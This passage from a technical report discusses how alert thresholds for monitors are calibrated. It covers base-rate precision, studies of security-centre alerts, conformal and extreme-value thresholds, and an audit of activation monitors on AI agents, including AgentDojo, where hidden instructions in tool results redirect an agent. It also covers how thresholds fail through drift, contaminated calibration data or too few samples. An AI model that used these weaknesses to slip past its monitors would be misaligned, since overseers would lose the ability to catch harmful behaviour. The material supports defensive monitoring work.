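False-positive rates depend on what counts as a true alert. In money-laundering monitoring, an alert usually counts as true if the bank decides to file a report, and the bank seldom learns whether the customer had committed a crime. Vendors and consultants often say that 90% or 95% of money-laundering alerts are false positives, usually without describing the sample, the alert rule or the definition of a false positive. Such a figure can't show whether thresholds are badly set, because even perfectly set thresholds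 would produce it if genuine cases were rare enough.

### Precision when attacks are rare

The share of real alerts follows from Bayes' rule. A harmful unit that raises an alert has probability πd, where π is the base rate and d the detection rate. A harmless unit that raises an alert has probability (1 − π)a, where a is the false-alarm rate. Together these cover all alerts, so

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

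*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the base-rate problem with an imaginary office network of a few dozen users, whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000.

With a perfect detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the system raises two true alarms for every false one, so precision is about 66%. If the detection rate falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even though the system detects every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and that people should judge its false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect.

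He treated each event of ten records as one possible alarm. The network produces 100,000 such events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day.

The formula implies that, for a rare target, at least half of all alerts are real only if a is no greater than about πd, the rate at which the monitor catches harmful units. If the example service's monitor detects 80% of harmful sessions, most alerts will be false once there are more than 0.8 false alarms a day, and its α allows 100 a day.

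Precision at this α is 0.8/(0.8 + 100), or 0.79%. Staff would review about 126 alerts for each harmful session they find, even with a perfectly set threshold.

| False alarms a day | Precision at 50% detection | At 80% detection | At 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,600 | 0.004% | 0.007% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.79% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 50% |

Correcting the lognormal threshold moves the service from the first row of the table to the second and improves precision more than a hundredfold at the same detection rate. Detecting all of the harmful sessions instead of half only doubles precision. Moving further down the table requires a higher threshold, which usually also lowers the detection rate, so an operator can't choose a row and a column independently.

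Because harmful sessions are rare, alerts can seem worthless and sessions without an alert can seem safe. If one session in a million is harmful and the monitor detects 80% of harmful sessions, the chance that a session without an alert is harmful is about 0.2 in a million. With no monitor, it would be one in a million. Both chances seem negligible, even though the monitor misses one harmful session in five.

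Axelsson compared his required false-alarm rate, about 1 in 100,000, with published test results. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had rates at least ten times too high. Three other systems came close to the requirement, but he doubted that their results would hold in the field. One of them was the best entrant in a large trial that used simulated traffic, run for the American defence research agency DARPA. Detection rates in that trial fell sharply for attacks that the systems' designers had not seen.

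The weakest part of Axelsson's argument is about how staff respond to false alarms. He thought they would come to ignore a system if half of its alarms were false, but he relied on studies of power stations, ships and factories, and noted that nobody had tested this in computer security. Whether 126 reviews for one detection is too many also depends on the stakes.

### The alerts that analysts receive

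In large organisations, a team called a security operations centre watches the network around the clock and reviews security alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, while four did not.

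The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of their own centre, not a measurement. Survey answers varied widely. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200 were legitimate. Senior managers passed the survey on to their staff, so the respondents were not a random sample of analysts.

Earlier interviews by other researchers found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem, which seemed to contradict the complaints about volume. Alahmadi and colleagues explained this with a distinction the analysts themselves made. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. One tool kept reporting out-of-date versions of Java that companies had knowingly left in place. Another raised an alarm for a database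 attack whenever a furniture seller sold a "drop table", because those words are also a command to delete data.

Benign triggers occur because the monitor's rule doesn't distinguish permitted activity from forbidden activity that looks the same. They are not a tail-estimation error or simply a result of low base rates. Raising the threshold may not help, since a benign trigger can score as high as an attack. Someone has to add information, such as that a particular server is supposed to scan the network every night.

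In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 115 million network alerts from the security centre of an American supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 of these alerts a day. Reading 24,000 alerts at one minute each would take 400 hours, although from 2020 the centre used software to handle some automatically.

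Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attacks. Precision is therefore 0.01% if failed attacks are defined as false positives, and at least 27% otherwise.

The 0.01% figure also depends on what counts as one alarm. It comes to about 12,000 alerts, but only 11 attacks succeeded in the period. In one of them, an intruder broke into a database server and used it to attack other machines, which produced more than 1,000 alerts of a single type. Merging related alerts into incidents would therefore change the apparent precision.

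Despite producing so many alerts, the network monitor could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. A high number of false alarms is therefore not evidence that a monitor catches most serious events. Yang and colleagues caution that the facility may differ from a company with a closed network, because it keeps much of its network open to outside researchers. They also had no access to alerts from other tools at the same centre, so the daily totals understate the centre's full alert load.

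The quality of alarm reviews matters as well as their number. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. The analysts judged correctly whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly. The study is small and doesn't measure how performance changes with workload.

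At low precision, even a modest error rate among reviewers has a large effect. Suppose the staff of the example service correctly judge 83% of harmful sessions and 83% of harmless ones. Each day, they would wrongly escalate 17 of the 100 false alarms and correctly escalate 0.66 of the 0.8 real alerts. Fewer than 4% of the escalated cases would be real, and the staff would have dismissed about one in six of the harmful sessions the monitor caught.

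### From fraud and intrusions to AI behaviour

The lessons about harmless activity apply almost unchanged to AI monitoring, because an AI service has plenty of harmless sessions to learn from. The operator can compare the number of alerts with the planned number and check separately for traffic sources that exceed it. Calibration data need screening so that abnormal events, like the Geant outage, aren't treated as normal. Above all, the operator should expect very low precision when the behaviour is very rare, and shouldn't take it as proof that the threshold is badly set.

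Benign triggers also occur in AI monitoring, such as a student taking apart old malware, and they may be harder to resolve there. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, an analyst could explain an alarming network scan by looking up the machine that had caused it and finding that it was meant to run scans. The operator of a public chatbot often knows little about users beyond what they type, and someone with harmful aims can also claim to be a student.

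Knowledge of harmful activity carries over much less well. When criminals use a stolen card, the owner usually notices and complains, so a card company collects many confirmed cases within weeks. It can use them to estimate the detection rate at each threshold and compare the losses with the cost of reviews. Money-laundering teams get weaker confirmation but still have many reviewed cases. The supercomputing centre has far fewer, with only 227 successful attacks recorded in 20 years. Network alerts could have revealed seven of 11 attacks, but a sample that small is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 31% to 89%.

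Catastrophic AI behaviour may have no confirmed cases, so an operator would have to estimate the detection rate from staged examples. The DARPA trial gives reason to distrust such estimates, because detection fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks. A bank can also correct a bad threshold after a month of unusual losses, but waiting for losses is unacceptable when a single miss could do irreversible damage.

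Reviewing a random sample of sessions that score just below the alert threshold can show whether the threshold is too high. Suppose the example service's monitor regularly places the day's one harmful session among the 900 sessions just below the threshold. If staff could review 90 of these at random each day, and could recognise the harmful one, they would find one about every ten days and learn that the threshold was too high. If the behaviour occurred once in ten years, the same daily reviews would have a 90% chance of finding nothing in a decade.

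## Thresholds that assume no distribution

An operator with many harmless sessions can limit false alarms without assuming anything about the tail of their scores. One way is to set the threshold using an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Another is to rank the scores from these calibration sessions and set the threshold at one of the highest. Neither method uses examples of harmful activity, so neither guarantees any detection rate.

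### Bounds from the mean and standard deviation

Chebyshev's inequality applies to any distribution with a finite variance. It puts at most 1/k² of the values k or more standard deviations from the mean, counting both directions. Cantelli's inequality counts only the upper side, where alerts occur:

share of scores at least k standard deviations above the mean ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, the operator sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for k, which gives k = √(1/α − 1). At α = 1 in 10,000, k is 99.995, only slightly less than the 100 that Chebyshev's inequality requires.

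For the lognormal scores used earlier, this puts the threshold at about 218, but the correct value is 41.2. The example service would get about one false alarm every four weeks instead of 100 a day. It would also miss a harmful session that scored 100, although hardly any harmless session scores that high.

The inequality is this loose because it has to cover some very odd distributions. Suppose a monitor scores 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless sessions at 0 and the remaining one at 10. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the score of 10 is 99.995 standard deviations above the mean, and exactly 1 in 10,000 sessions reaches it. No smaller k would be safe for this monitor, and the mean and standard deviation alone can't rule out such a distribution.

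Many sets of scores have a single peak, with scores becoming steadily rarer on either side of the most common value. For such distributions, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality reduces Chebyshev's limit to 4/(9k²) when k is above about 1.63. At k = 3, at most 4/81 of the values, just under 5%, lie in the two tails together. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) proves the inequality with elementary calculus. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) derives a limit for one tail, which is 4/9 of Cantelli's when k is at least √(5/3), or about 1.29. Setting this limit equal to α gives k = √(4/(9α) − 1) for any α up to 1/6.

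| Target false-alarm rate | k if scores are normal | k for any single-peaked distribution | k for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

Dropping the normal assumption raises the threshold modestly at 5% and enormously at 0.01%. Lognormal scores have a single peak, so the tighter inequality applies to them, but it still puts their threshold at about 146, which produces one false alarm every three days.

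Mercadier and Strobel tested their inequality on the share prices of 1,748 companies. The results of a statistical test were consistent with a single peak in 96% of cases and with a normal distribution in only 54%. In more than 21 million comparisons, the loss that a share exceeded on 1% of days was never above the inequality's bound. The comparisons used windows of 60 or 260 days, so they provide little evidence about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Monitor scores may also have several peaks. For example, a language model that scores from 1 to 10 may give some numbers more often than others, and a service with many security researchers among its users may have a second cluster of high but harmless scores.

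These inequalities require the true mean and standard deviation, and a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution often underestimates the standard deviation because it misses rare, extreme scores. If the variance is infinite, as in the heavy-tailed example with γ = 2, the inequalities give no bound. A version of Chebyshev's inequality works with a mean and standard deviation estimated from n observations, but its bound never falls below 1/(n + 1), however large k is. With 1,000 calibration sessions, no multiple of the standard deviation can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,001. Ranking the scores gives the same lowest bound without using the mean or standard deviation.

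### Ranking the calibration scores

Suppose the operator sorts the scores of m harmless sessions, sets the threshold at the r-th largest, and raises an alert only for scores strictly above it. Let q be the true false-alarm rate of this threshold. The operator can't observe q, but can work out how it varies from one calibration sample to another, and this variation is the same for every continuous distribution of harmless scores.

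We can see why by replacing each calibration score with the share of all harmless sessions that score higher. One harmless session in 20 is in the top 5%, one in 100 is in the top 1%, and so on, so this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest share, which is q, so q behaves like the r-th smallest of m random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It follows the Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, which has mean r/(m + 1).

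The threshold is too low, with q above α, exactly when fewer than r of the calibration scores fall in the top α of the benign distribution. Each score falls there with probability α, so

P(q > α) = sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of m. The operator decides how large a chance of a too-low threshold to accept, written δ, and uses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. At δ = 5%, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is within the target.

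This calculation predates the monitoring of language models. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses it to cap one kind of error for any classifier that produces a score. Its algorithm uses half of the harmless examples to build the classifier and the other half to set the threshold. By default, α and δ are both 5%.

The highest calibration score is the most cautious choice. With r = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − α)ᵐ, which is the chance that no calibration score falls in the top α. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

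m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score fails this requirement, every lower one fails too. The calibration sample must therefore be large enough for the highest score to meet it. With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 harmless units. For the example service, with α = 1 in 10,000 and the same δ, it is 29,956.

An operator with only the minimum sample must accept a threshold that is usually too high. A larger sample lets the operator use a lower rank and come closer to the planned 100 false alarms a day. The table uses 95% confidence, and the last column gives the median threshold for the lognormal scores.

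| Harmless sessions in the sample | Score used as the threshold | Average false alarms a day | Median threshold, lognormal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,956 | highest | 33 | 59 |
| 157,000 | 10th highest | 64 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 84th highest | 84 | 43 |

Even the smallest sample usually gives a much lower threshold than the 146 and 218 from the inequalities. But the threshold is the highest score in the sample, which varies a lot between samples. For lognormal scores, 90% of samples of 29,956 sessions give a threshold between about 41 and 104. A harmful session that scored 60 would raise an alert at about half of the operators who used this method.

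### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one sample

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn the ranks of past scores into guarantees about new ones. For a new session, it gives the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (m + 1)

If the new session is harmless, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. Raising an alert whenever p ≤ α is the same as using the r-th largest calibration score as the threshold, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down.

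On this basis the example service needs only 9,999 calibration sessions, a third of the minimum above, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) object in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy a company that has a single sample and will use it for many decisions.

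With 9,999 calibration sessions and the highest score as the threshold, the average across possible calibration samples is exactly 100 false alarms a day. But about 37% of samples would give more than 100, and 5% more than 300. Because the threshold is fixed, an operator who drew one of those samples would get the excess every day until they recalibrated.

Larger samples reduce the problem, but slowly when α is small. The variation in q, relative to its average, shrinks roughly as 1/√(mα), where mα is the number of calibration scores expected above the threshold. Bates and colleagues show that with 1,600 calibration points, a 10% target is fairly safe, but at a 1% target the true rate could still be above 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of that is about 3%. For the example service, q would typically vary by about 10% of its average with a million calibration sessions and by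 about 100% with 10,000.

The certificate from ranked scores covers one threshold, with α and δ chosen in advance. If staff want to move the threshold after looking at the calibration scores, they need a guarantee that covers all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by increasing the p-values. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. At 95% confidence, their formula requires about 60,000 calibration sessions for the smallest p-value to reach 1 in 10,000, twice the minimum for one fixed threshold.

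The best-known inequality for this purpose, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart inequality, would require more than 180 million samples. It allows the same error at every score, and an error that is harmless in the middle of the distribution can be many times larger than α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values calculated from the same calibration sample depend on one another. If the sample happens to contain unusually low scores, every new session looks more suspicious. This matters if the operator combines the p-values of many sessions to test whether any of them is harmful. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a common way of combining p-values, can then give far more false alarms than intended. With three times as many new sessions as calibration sessions, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the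 time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less affected. It limits the expected share of alerts that are false, which suits an operator who cares about precision, and Bates and colleagues prove that this limit still holds on average with conformal p-values. But the base-rate problem remains. On the example service, if at most half of the alerts may be false, the procedure raises an alert for a lone suspicious session only when its p-value is at most one in two million. That takes about two million calibration sessions, and the suspicious session has to score higher than all of them.

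### When the guarantee fails

A guarantee with stated confidence requires independent calibration units drawn from the same distribution as the harmless units in use. It also requires that the operator freeze the score before looking at the calibration units.

Calibration sessions are not independent when many come from the same source. Suppose 2,996 users each contribute ten nearly identical sessions. The sample has 29,960 sessions but only about 2,996 independent scores. The chance that a threshold set at the highest score gives too many false alarms is 74%, compared with 5% if all the sessions were independent.

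The guarantee on average needs only exchangeable scores, meaning that every order of the calibration and new scores is equally likely. Gao stresses that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the guarantee with stated confidence.

The ranking gives no protection if harmless activity in use differs from the calibration sample. For example, the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat messages flagged up to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat messages, and a larger WildChat sample would only have estimated the wrong quantile more precisely. A threshold from a fixed sample can't respond to drift, but some methods adjust the threshold as new scores arrive. *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) proposes one such method.

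A score is frozen if nobody changes the monitor, its prompt or the way it combines scores after seeing the calibration sample. If engineers train the monitor on the calibration sessions, it will probably score them lower than other harmless sessions, and the threshold will be too low. Choosing between versions causes a similar error. If engineers try 20 prompts on one calibration sample, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting a threshold that is too low, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Engineers who keep the prompt that catches the most staged attacks will tend to pick one whose threshold is too low, because a lower threshold catches more attacks.

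The calibration units must also be harmless, which is hard to ensure when nobody has read most of them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that harmful units in the sample often push the false-alarm rate well below its target. They tend to score high, so they raise the threshold. If they score lower than harmless units, the false-alarm rate can exceed the target.

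A threshold set at the highest calibration score is the most vulnerable to unnoticed harmful sessions in the calibration sample. If one such session had the highest score, it would set the threshold, and later sessions like it would raise no alert. With a million calibration sessions and the threshold at the 84th highest score, ten harmful sessions at the top would have much less effect. The threshold would be the 74th highest harmless score, and the average number of false alarms would fall from 84 a day to 74.

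The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, as long as only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alert. However, if the threshold is set at the monitor's maximum possible score, no score can raise an alert.

### Calibrating a task with many steps

The sample must use the same unit, such as a step or a task, that the operator uses to count false alarms. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task is 40.1% for ten steps, as in the earlier example, and 64.2% for 20. A certificate of 5% per step can therefore be correct even when staff get false alarms on most long tasks.

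To control the rate per task, the operator can take the highest score in each harmless calibration task and rank these maxima. Steps within a task can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the tasks are independent. However, this method reduces the sample size. Calibrating on 3,000 tasks with ten steps each produces 30,000 scores but only 3,000 maxima, a tenth of what the example service would need for a rate of 1 in 10,000 per task.

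The calibration tasks also need to be about as long as the tasks in use, because a longer task has more chances to produce a high score. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on tasks of 10 independent steps has a 22.6% rate on tasks of 50 such steps.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao tested ranked thresholds on activation monitors. The audit used four sets of data, each with a different thing to predict:

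- Models Under Pressure contains text inputs, and the monitor has to recognise those where the stakes are high.
- In the LASR data, the monitor has to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before it has written anything.
- AgentDojo tests agents that use software tools. An attacker hides an instruction in the result of a tool, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out.
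- In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in a web browser, and the monitor has to predict whether it will fail its task.

Only AgentDojo involves an agent doing something an attacker wants, so the audit mainly tests how thresholds behave and only partly tests how well monitors catch harm.

For each set, Gao built the monitors on one group of units and froze them. He then ranked the highest scores from each harmless calibration unit and set the threshold at the lowest one that met the target with 95% confidence. He did this for targets of 5% and 10%, and locked the thresholds before applying them to the test data. He compared monitors that used activations, monitors that used only the visible text and related information, and joint monitors that used both.

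| Test set and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% target | False alarms and detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64.2% | 2.3% and 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% and 71.9% | 9.1% and 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% and 2.6% | 20.0% and 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activation at the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
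| AgentDojo, average activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation at the last token | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the Models Under Pressure data, part of the low detection rate comes from the small calibration sample. With 69 units, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score, which has an average false-alarm rate of only 1.4%, well below the 5% target. Even so, the joint monitor, which also uses activations, caught 64.2% of the high-stakes inputs at that target, compared with 37.8% for the text monitor.

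More calibration data would have helped less in the LASR case. When Gao aimed the threshold directly at 5%, without the margin for confidence, detection rose only to about 75%. The rest of the shortfall came from refused requests whose scores overlapped with those of ordinary requests. Some test requests had appeared in the training data, but detection was almost the same on the 762 that had not.

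Gao had required detection of at least 80% at both false-alarm targets, and no monitor achieved it. A version of the LASR monitor trained to perform well only at false-alarm rates up to 10% raised detection at the 10% target from 77.8% to 81.1%, although its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar version for the 5% target made detection much worse, so the gain is weak evidence for that way of training.

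In the AgentDojo test, Gao ran the agent ten times on each case, with random variation, and treated the ten attempts as one unit. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had a safe attempt and 38 had an unsafe one, so 31 cases were used to measure both false alarms and detections.

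The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. A reader who saw only the AUROC would expect a useful monitor, although the two figures use different units: the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases.

At the 10% target, the AgentDojo monitor that used the last token gave false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, and the joint monitor on 15. The threshold met its target with 95% confidence, so a lack of calibration units alone does not explain these results. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%. Gao concluded that the distributions differed. However, he tested about 20 combinations of monitor and target, so the chance of at least one result this extreme in the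 audit could be as high as 3.5%, which makes bad luck unlikely but harder to rule out than 0.17% would imply.

The excess false-alarm rate also depended on using ten attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated with one, three or five attempts, the joint monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% target was between 10.6% and 11.8%. At the 5% target, the text monitor's detection rate fell from 35.7% with one attempt to 5.3% with ten. These comparisons involve as few as 14 unsafe cases, but they show how much a result can change when the operator redefines the alarm unit.

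An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one setting. At the 5% target, the text monitor gave false alarms on 2.7% of AgentDojo cases overall but on 14.3% of the cases set in Slack, a workplace chat program. All of its correct detections at that target were also in Slack cases.

Gao counted each type of task in ST-WebAgentBench once, which left only 23 independent harmless units for calibration. At 95% confidence, a target false-alarm rate of 10% needs 29 units and a target of 5% needs 59, so he set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. He warned against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero, since a monitor that is switched off would give the same result.

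Gao acknowledges that the samples are small and that AgentDojo's 38 unsafe cases fell short of the 40 he had planned. Both agent tests used one model with about seven billion parameters, the AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack, and the browser test covered one application. He had seen earlier results on the Models Under Pressure and LASR data before designing the analysis of those data. The audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general, and it did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms.

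All four calibration sets are far too small for the example service. The largest has 372 units, too few to certify a false-alarm rate below 0.8% at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.8% would allow 8,000 false alarms a day.

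## Extrapolating beyond the data with extreme value theory

Ranking the calibration scores can't give a threshold above the highest one. With 10,000 harmless sessions, the example service could use the highest score as a rough estimate of its 1-in-10,000 score, but its 1-in-a-million score would almost certainly be higher than any in the sample. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the tail beyond the data. In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) trace the theory to a 1953 storm flood that killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Statisticians then had to work out how high a dike must be for waves to pass over it only very rarely.

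### The generalized Pareto distribution

Suppose an operator picks a high cut-off u and keeps only the scores above it. The excess of each score is the amount by which it exceeds u. In the 1970s, Balkema and de Haan, and separately Pickands, proved that for a wide class of distributions the excesses approach one family of curves as u rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution:

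share of excesses larger than x ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the unit for measuring excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. Most authors call u a threshold, but "cut-off" avoids confusion with the alert threshold.

If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum, at u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), an exponential tail. The normal, gamma and lognormal distributions approach this case as u increases. Anthropic's forecasting paper uses this kind of tail to predict how often a model will misbehave. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with γ = 1/ξ, so the heavy-tailed version of the example service, with γ = 2, has ξ = 0.5.

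The curve can be extended because it keeps its form at higher cut-offs. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over any higher cut-off v, with the same shape ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u).

### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The standard way to use this result, called peaks over threshold, starts with choosing a cut-off. A low cut-off brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the limiting curve, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for making this choice and find none entirely satisfactory. They suggest keeping at least about 20 excesses, and a smaller share of the data as the sample grows. They doubt that a correct cut-off exists, because in most data the body of the distribution turns into the tail gradually.

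The operator then estimates σ and ξ from the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. If N of the n calibration scores exceed u, setting the estimated share of scores above t equal to α gives the alert threshold:

t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(αn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

When ξ is 0, this becomes t = u + σ × log(N/(αn)).

For the lognormal scores from earlier, with 10,000 calibration sessions, a cut-off at the 99th percentile (10.2) leaves 100 excesses. A fit to a very large sample would give σ ≈ 3.89 and ξ ≈ 0.22, and with these values the formula gives a threshold of about 41.3. The correct value is 41.2, and the rule based on the normal distribution gave 9.7.

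The last step is to check the fit. The operator can plot the excesses against the quantiles of the fitted curve, or refit with higher cut-offs and see whether the shape stays the same. The average excess should also change linearly as the cut-off rises. Belzile and Davison warn that plots of the refitted shape are hard to read because neighbouring estimates share most of their data, and that a stable shape does not guarantee a good fit. None of these checks can test the curve beyond the highest observed score.

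Their example of daily summer rainfall in Padova shows how much the choices matter. Procedures that fitted the full generalized Pareto curve kept between 34 and 663 excesses and estimated shapes from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the rainfall exceeded once in 100 years all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Estimates from a second group of procedures, which relied mostly on the Hill estimator, ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the highest values relative to the cut-off and works only for positive shapes. The agreement in the first group is encouraging, but it doesn't test extrapolation beyond the data, which cover 139 summers.

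### How much depends on the shape

The threshold depends more on ξ the further it is from the cut-off. The table gives this distance, in scale units, for a cut-off at the 99th percentile.

| Shape ξ | Distance to the 1-in-10,000 score | Distance to the 1-in-a-million score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 |

If the true shape parameter is 0.3 and the operator assumes 0, a threshold meant to produce 100 false alarms a day produces about 550. If the true value is 0 and the operator assumes 0.3, the threshold produces only one false alarm every two days, and the service misses harmful sessions that a correct threshold would have caught.

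The shape ξ is hard to estimate. In large samples, its standard error under maximum likelihood is about (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of excesses. The next table applies this to the lognormal scores. It compares the error in the fitted threshold with the error from counting (reading the 1-in-10,000 score directly from the ranked sample). The calculation allows for errors in the scale and shape partly cancelling.

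| Harmless sessions | Excesses over the 99th percentile | Standard error of the shape | Standard error of the threshold, fitted tail | Standard error of the threshold, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.27 | 18 | too few sessions |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 8 | rests on a single score |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Where counting is possible, the fitted tail reduces the error by only about a quarter. With 2,000 sessions, only the fitted tail can produce a threshold, but an error of 18 on a threshold of 41 leaves the number of false alarms very uncertain.

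Small samples also bias the estimates. In simulations with 20 to 50 excesses, Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, found that maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape. It also overestimates the scale, but this only partly compensates, so extrapolating far into the tail tends to underestimate the size of extreme events. A monitor's alert threshold is then set too low and produces more false alarms than planned.

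The same paper describes a disaster in the Venezuelan state of Vargas, where about 911 mm of rain fell in three days in December 1999 and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. An extreme value model fitted to the yearly maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates, but in 1998 the daily records contained no such event to show an analyst that the first model was wrong.

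An estimated threshold should therefore come with an interval, usually one that extends further above the estimate than below it. Belzile and Davison used data from 142 days of heavy rain at the nearby airport to estimate the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. A symmetric interval would have understated how extreme the rain could be.

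### Why the lognormal is a hard case

The lognormal distribution has a theoretical shape parameter of 0, but samples from it look heavier-tailed. With a million excesses, Belzile and Davison obtained a shape of 0.28 above the 80th percentile and 0.22 above the 99th. The shape falls towards 0 as the cut-off rises, but too slowly for any realistic sample to reach it.

Using the theoretical value makes the threshold worse. If an operator fixed the shape at 0 and fitted only the scale above the 99th percentile, the threshold would be about 33 instead of 41, and the example service would get about 230 false alarms a day. The fitted shape of 0.22 is wrong for the limit, but it describes the tail just beyond the data much better than 0 does.

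Extrapolation works only over a limited distance, because the lognormal tail keeps getting lighter while the fitted curve keeps the same shape. At 1 in a million, the correct threshold is 116, but the fit above the 99th percentile gives about 127. The fit above the 80th percentile gives about 180, so a harmful session scoring 150 would raise no alert. Collecting more data at the same cut-off would not remove either error.

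Normally distributed scores have the reverse problem. Their limiting shape is also 0, but Belzile and Davison's fits to ten million excesses gave shapes between −0.12 and −0.09. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the error from using the limiting shape for the largest of n normal values shrinks as 1/log n, so going from a thousand values to a million only halves it. With a shape suited to the sample size, the error shrinks as 1/(log n)², and the same increase quarters it. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) reports that convergence can be even slower for some distributions, and that the errors can become severe when the fit is extrapolated beyond the data.

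### SPOT, a version for streams of scores

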